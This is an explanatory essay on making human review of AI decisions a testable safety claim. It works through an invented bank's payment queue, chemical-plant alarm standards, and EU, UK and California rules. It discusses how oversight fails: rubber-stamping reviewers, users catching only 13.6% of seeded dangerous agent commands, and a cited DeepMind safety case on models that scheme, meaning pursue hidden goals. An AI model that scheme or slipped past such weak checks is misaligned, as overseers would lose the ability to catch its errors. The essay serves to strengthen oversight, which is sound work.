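# Human review of AI exceptions as a safety claim: designing, sizing and testing an override queue

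## What an override queue is and what its operator claims for it

In human review of AI exceptions, an AI system decides most cases alone and the rest go to people who can change or stop its decision. An exception is a case that the system, or a rule around it, refers to a person. An override queue is the set of exceptions waiting for review. Banks use this arrangement for payments, hospitals for scans, and social networks for posts that users report. Software companies use it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask permission before some of them.

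Operators also cite these queues as a reason to think the system is safe, usually by saying that there is a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people commonly offer this as the answer to the risks of AI agents, and object that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complain that the phrase leaves out who the human is and whether that person can override the tool or only watch it and report faults. These complaints are fair, because an operator can have trained people working through a queue and still get almost the same outcomes as the AI would have produced alone.

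### One payment's way through the queue

An imaginary bank will serve as the running example. The general pattern is real enough: according to PYMNTS's *Automation and AI Move Deeper Into Payment Exceptions* (2026), much payment processing already happens without an employee touching the transaction, and staff step in when something fails, does not match or needs investigation. The figures are invented:

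- The bank's AI settles 12,000 payments in an eight-hour day, releasing or refusing each one.
- 1% of its decisions are wrong, which makes 120 a day.
- 4% of cases go to five reviewers. That is 480 a day, or 60 an hour.
- A reviewer needs four minutes for a case, on average.
- Ten minutes after a case joins the queue, the AI's decision takes effect unless a reviewer has changed it.

Say a customer who normally sends small sums to relatives tries to send £6,000 to a new account. The AI provisionally decides to release the money, but the payment's fraud score is close to the line between releasing and refusing. That score is the trigger, the feature of the case that sets off a referral. The referral rule is the bank's policy on which triggers count. It could cover borderline scores, large sums, new payees or all of these. It could also depend on the consequences of the decision. In Dinstein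 and Kim's example of a customer-service chatbot, a question about where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while approving a reimbursement may need a person.

Somebody has to write this rule and build it into the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that an automated system will hand over unusual cases unprompted. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if it has no mechanism for deferring to a person.

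The payment now waits in line. When a reviewer opens it, she can release the money, refuse it, ring the customer or pass the case to a specialist. If nobody gets to it within ten minutes, the default action follows. At this bank, the AI's decision then stands and the bank sends the £6,000. The decision deadline is the time after which a reviewer's decision can no longer prevent the harm. In this example it falls at the same minute as the default action, because we assume the bank cannot get money back once it has gone. A different bank might hold every unreviewed payment until someone looked at it. With the same five reviewers and the same queue, its customers would miss rent payments on a bad day instead of losing money to fraudsters.

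### Counting the bank's errors

When checking for fraud, the AI can refuse an honest payment, which is a false positive, or release a fraudulent one, which is a false negative. The bank's 120 daily errors are some mixture of the two.

The referral rule is also a test, but it tests for wrong decisions rather than fraud. A correct AI decision that goes to a reviewer is a false positive of the rule, and a wrong decision that never reaches a reviewer is a false negative. The base rate is how common something is before any test, which here is the 1% of decisions that are wrong.

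The invented figures set limits on how good the bank's referral rule could be, but they don't determine how good it is. The best possible rule would include all 120 wrong decisions in the 480 referrals, while a useless rule would refer 4% of cases at random.

| Of 12,000 decisions in a day | Best possible rule | Random referral |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and a reviewer gets the case | 120 | about 5 |
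| Wrong, and no reviewer gets the case (false negatives) | 0 | about 115 |
| Right, and a reviewer gets the case (false positives) | 360 | about 475 |
| Right, and no reviewer gets the case | 11,520 | about 11,405 |

Even in the best column, three referrals in four are false positives because the AI makes few errors, not because the rule is bad. The rule flags only about 3% of the AI's correct decisions, but there are 11,880 of those and just 120 wrong ones. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the same 3% would produce roughly 330 false alarms against 1,200 real errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, where most actions are harmless and even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the people checking the flags.

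A perfect reviewer at this bank would therefore agree with the AI at least 75% of the time, and far more often if the referral rule is mediocre. High agreement does not prove that reviewers have stopped looking, although they might stop when agreement is high. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about automation complacency, in which bored staff miss the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues list both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, as obstacles to oversight.

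### Before the decision, during the run, after the fact

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person, the person is a gate. If it continues by default, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not necessary to it. They compare two neighbouring levels from an older scale of automation. On one, the computer acts if the human approves; on the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, whereas the scale treats the change as one more increment of machine authority. The imaginary bank's reviewers have the veto, so if they are slow or away, the AI's decision stands.

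One machine can contain both arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Remote staff can also be gates. During San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stood waiting for answers from remote staff.

Some industry terms for human oversight differ only by preposition. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The terms are useful, but writers use them loosely, and *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that saying a human is in, on or next to a loop tells readers little about who controls what.

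For judging a safety claim, timing is more useful:

- **Review before a decision takes effect.** The case waits, with or without a time limit, while a person looks at it. The bank's queue works this way.
- **Supervision while a system runs.** A person watches a system that is already acting and can step in, like a safety driver in a test car.
- **Review on appeal.** The decision has taken effect, someone objects, and a person looks at it again.

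Periodic audits of logs also come after the fact and can change only the system's future behaviour. Baum and Laux point out that if decisions sit in a batch until a reviewer releases them, the review still comes before they take effect, however long the batch sits. The EDPS considers the live stage the most consequential, since a person can still intervene before the output causes harm. From here on, "override queue" means review before a decision takes effect or supervision while the system is running. Appeals and audits matter mainly as evidence of how well the queue worked.

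### Would outcomes differ without the reviewers?

An override queue is governing if its reviewers change wrong outcomes often enough, and soon enough, to reduce harm by a stated amount. An absorbing queue takes in uncertain cases but leaves outcomes about the same as they would have been without review. To classify the bank's queue, one would compare the day's outcomes with those that would have followed if all 480 referred decisions had taken effect as the AI made them, without the five reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by much the same standard, which is how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

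For gates, the test should compare the person with a machine that approves everything. Removing the person without a replacement would let nothing through, which would make any gate look powerful.

Permission prompts for coding agents show why. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve individual commands before they run, and each prompt is a gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%, which is weak evidence by itself because, for the base-rate reason above, most of the commands were probably safe. An experiment gives better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt in which the command had been replaced with a plainly dangerous one, and they caught it 13.6% of the time. Approving everything would have caught none, so this queue is close to absorbing. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts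 with an automated check, however, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval as a whole.

Breast screening offers something nearer to a governing queue. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study of the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, in which an AI tool replaced the second of the two human readers and 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls of healthy women. They also overruled its recalls of some women whose cancers were found later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Because reviewers changed outcomes in both directions, any account of a queue's benefit has to subtract the errors they introduce from the errors they correct.

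That study was retrospective. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, took place during live screening. Human readers made the initial decision, and if they chose not to recall a woman the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. Without that review, these women would not have been recalled, so every cancer it found counted as a changed outcome.

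In *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, Bhasker (2026) argues that human review only relocates AI's errors. This describes many queues, but the screening arbitrators removed some errors and added others, which is a reason to doubt that it is always true.

Payments provide examples of both kinds, sometimes at the same bank. Santander UK has a specialist team that steps in when it suspects a fraudster is manipulating a customer. The team stopped £3.5 million from going to criminals in the first half of 2025, according to The Independent's *Team breaking scams ‘spell’ stops £3.5m going to criminals*. The removal test applies whether or not AI raises the suspicions. In another Santander case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5354745*, the bank called the customer only after all the disputed payments had gone out. The ombudsman concluded that a call before the fourth payment would have uncovered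 the scam. Santander replied that she might have carried on anyway, which uses the removal test to argue that an earlier call might have made no difference.

On a larger scale, late review leaves a whole queue of warnings unread. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 transaction-monitoring alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025). In a later period the regulator examined, an average of 129 days passed between an alert and the report to the authorities. The regulator found that potentially illicit activity continued on the platform in the meantime. Block paid a $40 million penalty for this and other compliance failures. The alerts came from monitoring software, not necessarily AI, but a queue of AI referrals can back up in the same way.

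Meta's default is to close a user's report if nobody reviews it within 48 hours. The digital-rights database CYRILLA summarises a case in which a Facebook user reported a post three times for violence and incitement. Nobody reviewed the reports in time, so they closed automatically and the post stayed up.

Prompt review can also make no difference if later steps don't speed up. In the LungIMPACT trial, which UCLH (2026) led, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays forward for early reading. Radiologists reported on them sooner, but patients still waited for CT scans and appointments, so diagnosis was not significantly faster. Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* gives a median time to diagnosis of 44 days with the AI and 46 without. An operator who measured only how soon X-rays were read would have reported a success. Radiologists read the X-rays in both arms,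 so the trial tested the ordering of the queue and not the value of having readers.

Review is nominal when it exists on paper but reviewers lack the time, information, authority or attention to change outcomes. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories of support and advisers could formally override it. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Lack of attention was the problem in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

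The imaginary bank might tell its regulator that every uncertain payment goes to a trained person who can overrule the AI. That statement could be true whether the reviewers stop all 120 of a day's wrong decisions or none of them.

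## Stating the claim so that it can be proved false

The bank's statement fits either result because it doesn't say which harm the reviewers prevent, how soon they must act or how many errors they stop. A testable claim needs to specify all three. A regulator could visit the office, interview the reviewers and read the override policy without finding anything that would prove the bank's statement wrong.

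AI developers leave the same gaps. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, about whether its models can scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument relies on human oversight without defining that oversight in operational terms. The reviewers add that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically check.

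The hazard has to be specific enough to show whether a reviewer could see it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an AI agent's overall plan and therefore cannot catch a wrong value in one of its commands. In a worked example about a hiring tool, Gaube and colleagues specify how the AI may be unfair. The hazard is that the transcription software makes more errors for some applicants, so the module that evaluates them receives inaccurate transcripts. This description makes it clear that a reviewer who reads only the transcript may miss the problem.

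The hazard for the bank is that a wrong AI decision takes effect and the bank sends money to a fraudster or refuses an honest customer's payment. The deadline is ten minutes after the case joins the queue, but the number is harder to set.

### Multiplying the four links

A reviewer stops an error only if four things happen in a row:

> share of AI errors stopped = share referred × share reviewed before the deadline × detection rate × share of corrections that take effect

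Each term is a share of the wrong decisions that made it through the previous step. The share referred is the share of the AI's *wrong* decisions that go to the queue, not the 4% of all payments that go there. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to reviewers that they recognise as wrong. A reviewer who recognises a wrong decision may still fail to correct it, for instance if they pass the case to a specialist and the ten minutes run out.

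Suppose the bank's four shares are 0.70, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95. These figures are invented too.

| Step | Share | Wrong decisions remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides wrongly | – | 120 | – |
| The rule refers the case | 0.70 | 84 | 36 |
| A reviewer opens it in time | 0.95 | 80 | 4 |
| She recognises the error | 0.60 | 48 | 32 |
| Her correction takes effect | 0.95 | 45 | 3 |

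The product of the four shares is about 0.38, so the reviewers stop about 45 of the day's 120 errors and the other 75 go through. None of the shares looks very bad on its own, and two look very good.

Even flawless reviewers with unlimited time would stop only 84 errors, or 70%, because the other 36 are never referred to them. If the bank trained its reviewers to catch 90% of the errors they review, the number stopped would rise from 45 to 68. If the bank also improved its referral rule to catch 90% of wrong decisions, the number would rise to 88.

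Safety engineers usually express such results as a risk reduction factor, the expected harm without the safeguard divided by the expected harm with it. If we count errors as the harm, the bank's factor is 120 divided by 75, or 1.6. A tenfold reduction would leave 12 errors a day, so the chain would have to stop 90% of them. If the four links were equally good, each would need to work about 97% of the time, since 0.97 to the fourth power is roughly 0.9.

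The calculation is less accurate when its measurements come from different conditions. If the bank measures detection on easy errors in a quiet hour, but the referral rule sends reviewers mostly hard ones at busy times, the product will be too high.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a close parallel in US food assistance, a system in which AI flags possible mistakes in benefit decisions and experienced staff check the flags before any money goes out. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that review corrects 80% of the real errors it covers. If staff check every flag, they fix 64% of detectable errors. But the AI never flags income from a job the applicant didn't disclose, because that income leaves no trace in the file. If such errors made up a third of the total, the share of all errors fixed would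 drop to about 43%. Correction is also a separate step, since a reviewer who confirms an error sends the case back to the original caseworker to correct. Because the 80% figures are assumptions, the simulation doesn't measure how good real reviewers are.

Its source data do show how to measure the errors that nobody refers. Every month, state administrators draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and state auditors interview those households again and collect new information about their circumstances. The bank would need something similar, and it would be expensive. The bank's 36 unreferred errors are spread across 11,520 payments that the AI settled alone, or about three in every thousand. A random sample of 5,000 of these payments would find about 16 errors, but chance could easily make it 8 or 24. The estimated share of errors referred, which caps the whole result and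 is the hardest link to measure, could then be anywhere between 60% and 82%.

Reviewers also make false overrides, which are changes to AI decisions that were right. On a normal day they look at about 376 correct decisions, and if they wrongly change 3% of those, they add 11 errors, so the net reduction is 34 errors rather than 45. Counting errors also gives a refused £20 payment the same weight as a £6,000 loss. A bank that cares mainly about money should weight each error by its cost, as the food-assistance programme does when it measures its error rate in dollars. Either measure is legitimate, but the bank has to state in the claim which one it uses.

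### What chemical plants require of an operator

Chemical plants and fuel depots face the same question when they rely on a person to answer an alarm. They usually use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes as a simplified way to estimate an accident's risk to the nearest order of magnitude. The analyst estimates how often a fault will start the accident, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. If a tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years and the only safeguard fails one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in a hundred years.

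An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, and the usual failure probability is 0.1. Bridges and Clark put the figure at about 0.05 under ideal conditions, which analysts normally round up. Guidance on control systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives 0.1 as typical of a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

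A failure probability of 0.1 equals a risk reduction factor of 10, and the rules change above that factor. Up to 10, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and response as a low-integrity function. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* still calls for competent staff, a precise specification, periodic testing and control over changes. Above 10, the operator becomes part of a safety instrumented system, which has to meet the much more demanding BS EN 61511. *Evaluating Human Response to an Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for checking whether an operator can be credited with one factor of ten, but does not cover claims for two.

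Plants don't get the 0.1 automatically. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether they do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. The instrument has to work, the alarm has to sound, and the operator has to notice it, perhaps during a flood of other alarms, and know what to do. An operator could pass a training course and still be too slow, yet Bridges and Clark complain that some organisations claim 0.1 because they have a written procedure and a training programme.

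*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out what a plant should show instead. The response must be independent of the fault and of the other safeguards, and the operator must be able to complete it in time. The plant must also keep operators practiced in the response, test the response, and audit the tests.

Under their timing rule, the time allowed for the response should be no more than half the time between the start of the problem and the accident. It should also be more than ten minutes if someone has to go out into the plant, or five if everything happens in the control room. That time must cover noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. They allow five minutes for the decision alone in a simple plant and ten in a complex one. If the operator has to diagnose a new kind of fault, LOPA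 gives no credit for the response.

They then offer a quick screen made up of four statements:

- The operator has less than 15 minutes to notice, diagnose and act.
- The operator has to respond without explicit criteria and instructions.
- A critical or emergency response involves several people.
- The operator gets no feedback on whether the action worked.

If all four are false, the plant may use 0.1 without further calculation. If any is true, it has to justify the figure with a more detailed estimate or its own data.

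Three companies collected such data by handing randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timing their responses. In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, nobody failed. Average response times ranged from two to seven minutes, and the time limits ranged from ten to thirty. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event, but this adjustment has no effect when the observed rate is zero.

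That result is weaker than it looks for any single alarm. Some alarms had only five drills, and five successes are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. A plant would need 59 drills on one alarm without a failure to be 95% confident that the doubled rate was below 10%. Together, the 98 drills support the usual figure if operators respond about equally well to different alarms, as the three sites believed. The drills also began with the card already in the operator's hand, so they did not test whether he would have noticed the alarm.

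### Where the bank's reviewers differ

The bank fails the screen because its reviewers have ten minutes, not fifteen, and it refers borderline payments largely because its explicit criteria don't settle them. Some cases also need a specialist as well as a reviewer, and a reviewer who refuses a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. The bank fails the timing rule too. Half of ten minutes is five, and even a control-room response should have more than that. A review takes four minutes on average, which would leave only one of the five minutes for waiting in line. Gaube and colleagues' hiring example would also fail, because its overseers decide for themselves when to intervene.

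The bank's referral rule has a deeper problem if it relies on the AI's own fraud score, because the check is then not independent of the AI. An AI that mistakes a fraud for a routine payment may give it a low score, and then no reviewer sees it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, rules out a similar dependence. If a tank overfills because its gauge has failed, the operator can't count an alarm as a safeguard if it relies on the same gauge. Referring payments that are large or go to new payees would help, because the amount and the payee don't depend on the AI's judgement.

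The reviewer isn't independent either, since she sees the AI's answer before giving her own. The Buncefield guidance asks why a checker would spot an error that the first person missed. A checker who uses the same faulty information can be expected to repeat the mistake, so the check is worth nothing. The guidance grades dependence from complete to low, and allows no credit for the check if there is doubt. A bank reviewer who looks at the AI's recommendation and the same transaction record is close to complete dependence. She is less dependent if she rings the customer, because she then learns something the AI did not know.

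Judging a case is also harder than answering an alarm. An operator whose compressor is overheating has a written guide and, usually, a right answer. The reviewer has to decide whether a man sending £6,000 to a new account is buying a car or being defrauded. That case looks more like the new kind of fault that LOPA excludes.

Even if the bank could justify 0.1, that failure rate would let through far more errors there than in a low-demand safety system, which HSE defines as one that has to act no more than once a year. At one demand a year, a safeguard that fails one time in ten lets through about one accident a decade. The bank's AI makes 120 errors a day, so the same safeguard would let through about 12 a day.

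These objections count against borrowing the plants' number but not against using their method, because Bridges and colleagues rank a site's own data above expert judgement, generic figures and calculated predictions. If the bank can measure what its reviewers do, it need not prove that a fraud reviewer resembles a control-room operator. The measured figure may be far worse than the generic one. When Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into Claude Code's permission prompts, the testers caught 13.6% of them, whereas a failure probability of 0.1 would mean catching 90%.

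The bank can also run tests more easily than the plants, because it can mix seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong AI decision, into the 480 cases its reviewers handle each day. Bridges and Clark consider a site with 20 operators and 130 alarms, where drilling every operator on every alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills and about 430 hours of staff time. But like the plants' cards, a case placed directly in the queue tests the reviewer and not the referral rule, so the bank still has to investigate a sample of the payments that no reviewer saw.

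### A model claim

The bank expects to stop 38% of errors, but it should promise less, because its monthly samples could be several percentage points out in either direction. A limit of 30% leaves room for bad luck and would still expose a serious decline. The claim should also give the staffing and volume at which it holds, or the bank could blame any bad month on a rush. In full, it might read:

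> With five trained reviewers on duty and no more than 60 referrals an hour, our reviewers stop at least 30% of the AI's wrong payment decisions before they take effect. A decision is wrong if a full investigation finds that it would release a fraudulent payment or refuse an honest one. The AI's decision takes effect ten minutes after a case joins the queue, or at once if the AI does not refer the case. Wrong decisions that are never referred, or that no reviewer opens in time, count as errors we failed to stop. Our reviewers also wrongly change no more than 3% of the correct decisions they review. Each month, staff from outside the review team investigate random samples of 5,000 payments that the AI settled alone and 1,000 that it referred. They test the reviewers with 200 seeded errors and check the payment records to see which reviews came in time and which corrections took effect. They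 then multiply the shares of wrong decisions referred, referrals reviewed in time, errors caught by reviewers and corrections that took effect. They send the regulator the result and the number of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly changed. If the result is below 30%, or reviewers wrongly change more than 3% of the correct decisions they review, this claim is false for that month, and we will stop citing human review as a safeguard until a later month meets both limits.

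## What the law accepts as human review

The major laws on human review deal with who the reviewer is, what she can change and when she looks at the case. None would make the bank promise to stop 30% of errors, or any other share. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee certain systems. Privacy laws in the EU, the UK and California instead restrict decisions that software takes alone. A company can escape some or all of those restrictions by showing enough human involvement, which gives it a reason to overstate what its reviewers do.

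### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the organisation must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems) | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, reverse or stop it | The developer designs the system for oversight. The organisation using it appoints overseers with competence, training, authority and support, monitors the system and keeps logs | Starts 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
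| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Change the decision, with the competence to do so, after considering the relevant data | Let software alone take significant decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Have "meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Tell people about significant decisions that software takes alone, let them comment and object, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions protect sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026, with guidance still in draft |
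| California's automated-decision rules | Interpret and use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | If no such person takes part, notify people, explain decisions on request and offer an opt-out, with exceptions | Duties start 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 calls for effective oversight and lists the abilities overseers need, but it sets no minimum for how many faults they must catch. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation. The imaginary bank's fraud AI would not be subject to these duties even inside the EU, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud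 detection.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In their 2017 guidelines, European regulators said that a company can't avoid the article by adding token human review, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two separate companies, but the court's reasoning also casts doubt on review by anyone who mostly follows a score.

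The EDPS gives an example from Durham, England, where police officers had the final say on whether suspects went into custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the risk category an algorithm had assigned. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were running alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations, though this advice is not a legal interpretation.

The UK has loosened its rule. Its version of Article 22 used to prohibit most significant decisions by software alone, and the new articles generally allow them with safeguards. They do not apply retroactively, Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March,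 *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human review of every decision about a person before it takes effect. Spot checks don't qualify because they leave some decisions unchecked, and designing the system doesn't count as review either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

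The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon*, and the ICO lists the final version for winter 2026. The ICO still called the guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It is also preparing a formal code of practice on AI, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises companies to start assessing their systems before the code arrives.

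Under the ICO's draft, the bank's queue leaves a large gap. If reviewers open 95% of the 480 referrals in time, they look at about 456 of the day's 12,000 decisions, and software alone makes the other 11,544. Many of those aren't significant, such as refusing a £20 payment that the customer can make another way. But the ICO says that freezing someone's account over suspected fraud can be significant. It also advises giving the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can reliably tell who will suffer a significant effect. The bank may let its AI decide these cases, but it can't tell those customers that a person took part.

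### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts and for not telling drivers enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. According to the regulators' summary, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software suspended drivers temporarily if it flagged possible fraud or if customers rated them too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. In CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch one, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

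Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made one permanent without human review. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. Uber considers the fine disproportionate because, it said, only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

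Uber and the authority therefore disagree about what happened to drivers with low ratings. For suspected fraud, they disagree mainly about timing. Even on Uber's account, the promised review came before a permanent ban but after the suspension, when the driver had already stopped earning. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The EDPB reported in October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and that no court had given a final ruling.

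An earlier case shows that having staff involved may not be enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered other Uber deactivations, which the company said its risk team had decided. The court found the team's involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its members had. Uber might have won that point with better evidence about its staff, but that evidence would not have shown how many wrong deactivations they prevented.

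### Employers who thought people were deciding

In a government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI said they check automated outputs, and 2% said they have no oversight. But the ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers about hiring between March 2025 and January 2026, all of whom took part voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably letting software alone make significant decisions.

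Most of these employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* adds that human involvement was especially limited in shortlisting. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully reads only the top 50 applications. The manager could honestly say that a human chooses every new employee, even though the software rejected the other 950 applicants without anyone opening their applications.

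The ICO tells employers who use human involvement in hiring to apply it consistently to all candidates at a given stage. Its findings come from voluntary conversations, not an audit, so they can't show how common the problem is nationally. Employers with worse practices may also have been less willing to talk.

### Passing the legal test while missing most errors

Suppose the bank also uses AI to recommend which accounts to close for suspected fraud. These figures are invented too. The AI recommends 60 closures a day, of which six are wrong. Every recommendation goes to a trained reviewer before anything happens to the account. She spends seven minutes on each one, reads the same records the AI used, writes down her reasons and can refuse the closure.

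One of the six customers received several transfers from relatives abroad, which look like payments from fraud victims. The records don't explain the transfers, so the reviewer agrees with the AI. She makes similar mistakes in four other cases, and five honest customers lose their accounts. Her review stops one of the six wrong closures, or 17%.

This process would probably satisfy the ICO's draft criteria, because the reviewer has training, authority and time, considers the relevant data, and acts before the closure. She would also meet California's definition of human involvement, which requires her to know how to use the output, analyse it and be able to change the decision. A regulator might argue that reviewers who change so little have no "actual impact on the outcome", a phrase in the ICO's draft. But the draft sets no minimum, and she did change one outcome that day, when even a perfect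 reviewer would have changed only six of the 60.

The payment queue, by contrast, stops about 38% of the AI's errors, more than twice the share for account closures, but no human is involved in 96% of its decisions. A legal opinion that the bank complies would therefore be poor evidence for its safety claim, and meeting that claim would not make the bank compliant. An EDPS discussion paper comes closer to a safety test by defining oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but the paper doesn't bind the bank.

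### Sorting the EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned that paper into a self-assessment for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Roughly a quarter of its about 40 items would give an organisation information about its reviewers' performance or workload. The rest establish that people, training, powers or procedures exist.

| Part of the checklist | Items that measure performance or workload | Items that establish presence, training, authority or procedure |
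|---|---|---|
| Governance | – | Documented roles and escalation |
| User training | – | Onboarding, exercises on known failures, ethics, automation bias |
| Accountability | – | Root-cause analysis, audit trails, recorded lessons, fresh look at oversight after system updates |
| Engagement | Indicators such as error detection rate and override frequency; effect of oversight on decision quality; regular reports to management | Training for top managers |
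| Explainability | – | Plain-language reasons, traceable decisions, confidence scores |
| Four-eyes principle | Agreement rates between operators | Several independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions, and a way to settle disagreements |
| Feedback | – | Appeals, and use of feedback to improve the system |
| Expertise | – | List of the skills each role needs |
| Critical awareness | Tests of operators' decisions without the system's help | Rotation between tasks |
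| Authorisation | – | Written duties, power to override, power to stop the system without reprisal |
| Time for review | Maximum workload per shift | No other duties during oversight, cool-down periods |
| Interface | Average reaction time | Usability tests, accessible override button, hidden personal data |
| Auditing | Recording and analysis of all overrides | Internal and third-party audits |
| Vigilance | Accuracy and speed on injected anomalies | – |
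| Sampling | Analysis of a set share of logs, such as 10%, covering different outcomes | – |

The injected anomalies are the most useful item for a safety claim because they are seeded errors, which measure the detection rate directly. The EDPS recommends them only where the test won't harm operators' performance or affect members of the public.

Some of the other figures are easy to misread. Override frequency depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how carefully people check it. Two reviewers who make the same mistakes will have a high agreement rate. Logs record what the AI decided but not whether it was right, so a 10% sample reveals missed errors only if somebody investigates the cases. A workload quota limits how much reviewers have to do but doesn't measure how well they do it. The bank could meet a quota requirement without changing anything by setting the quota at 96 cases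 a day, which each of its five reviewers already handles.

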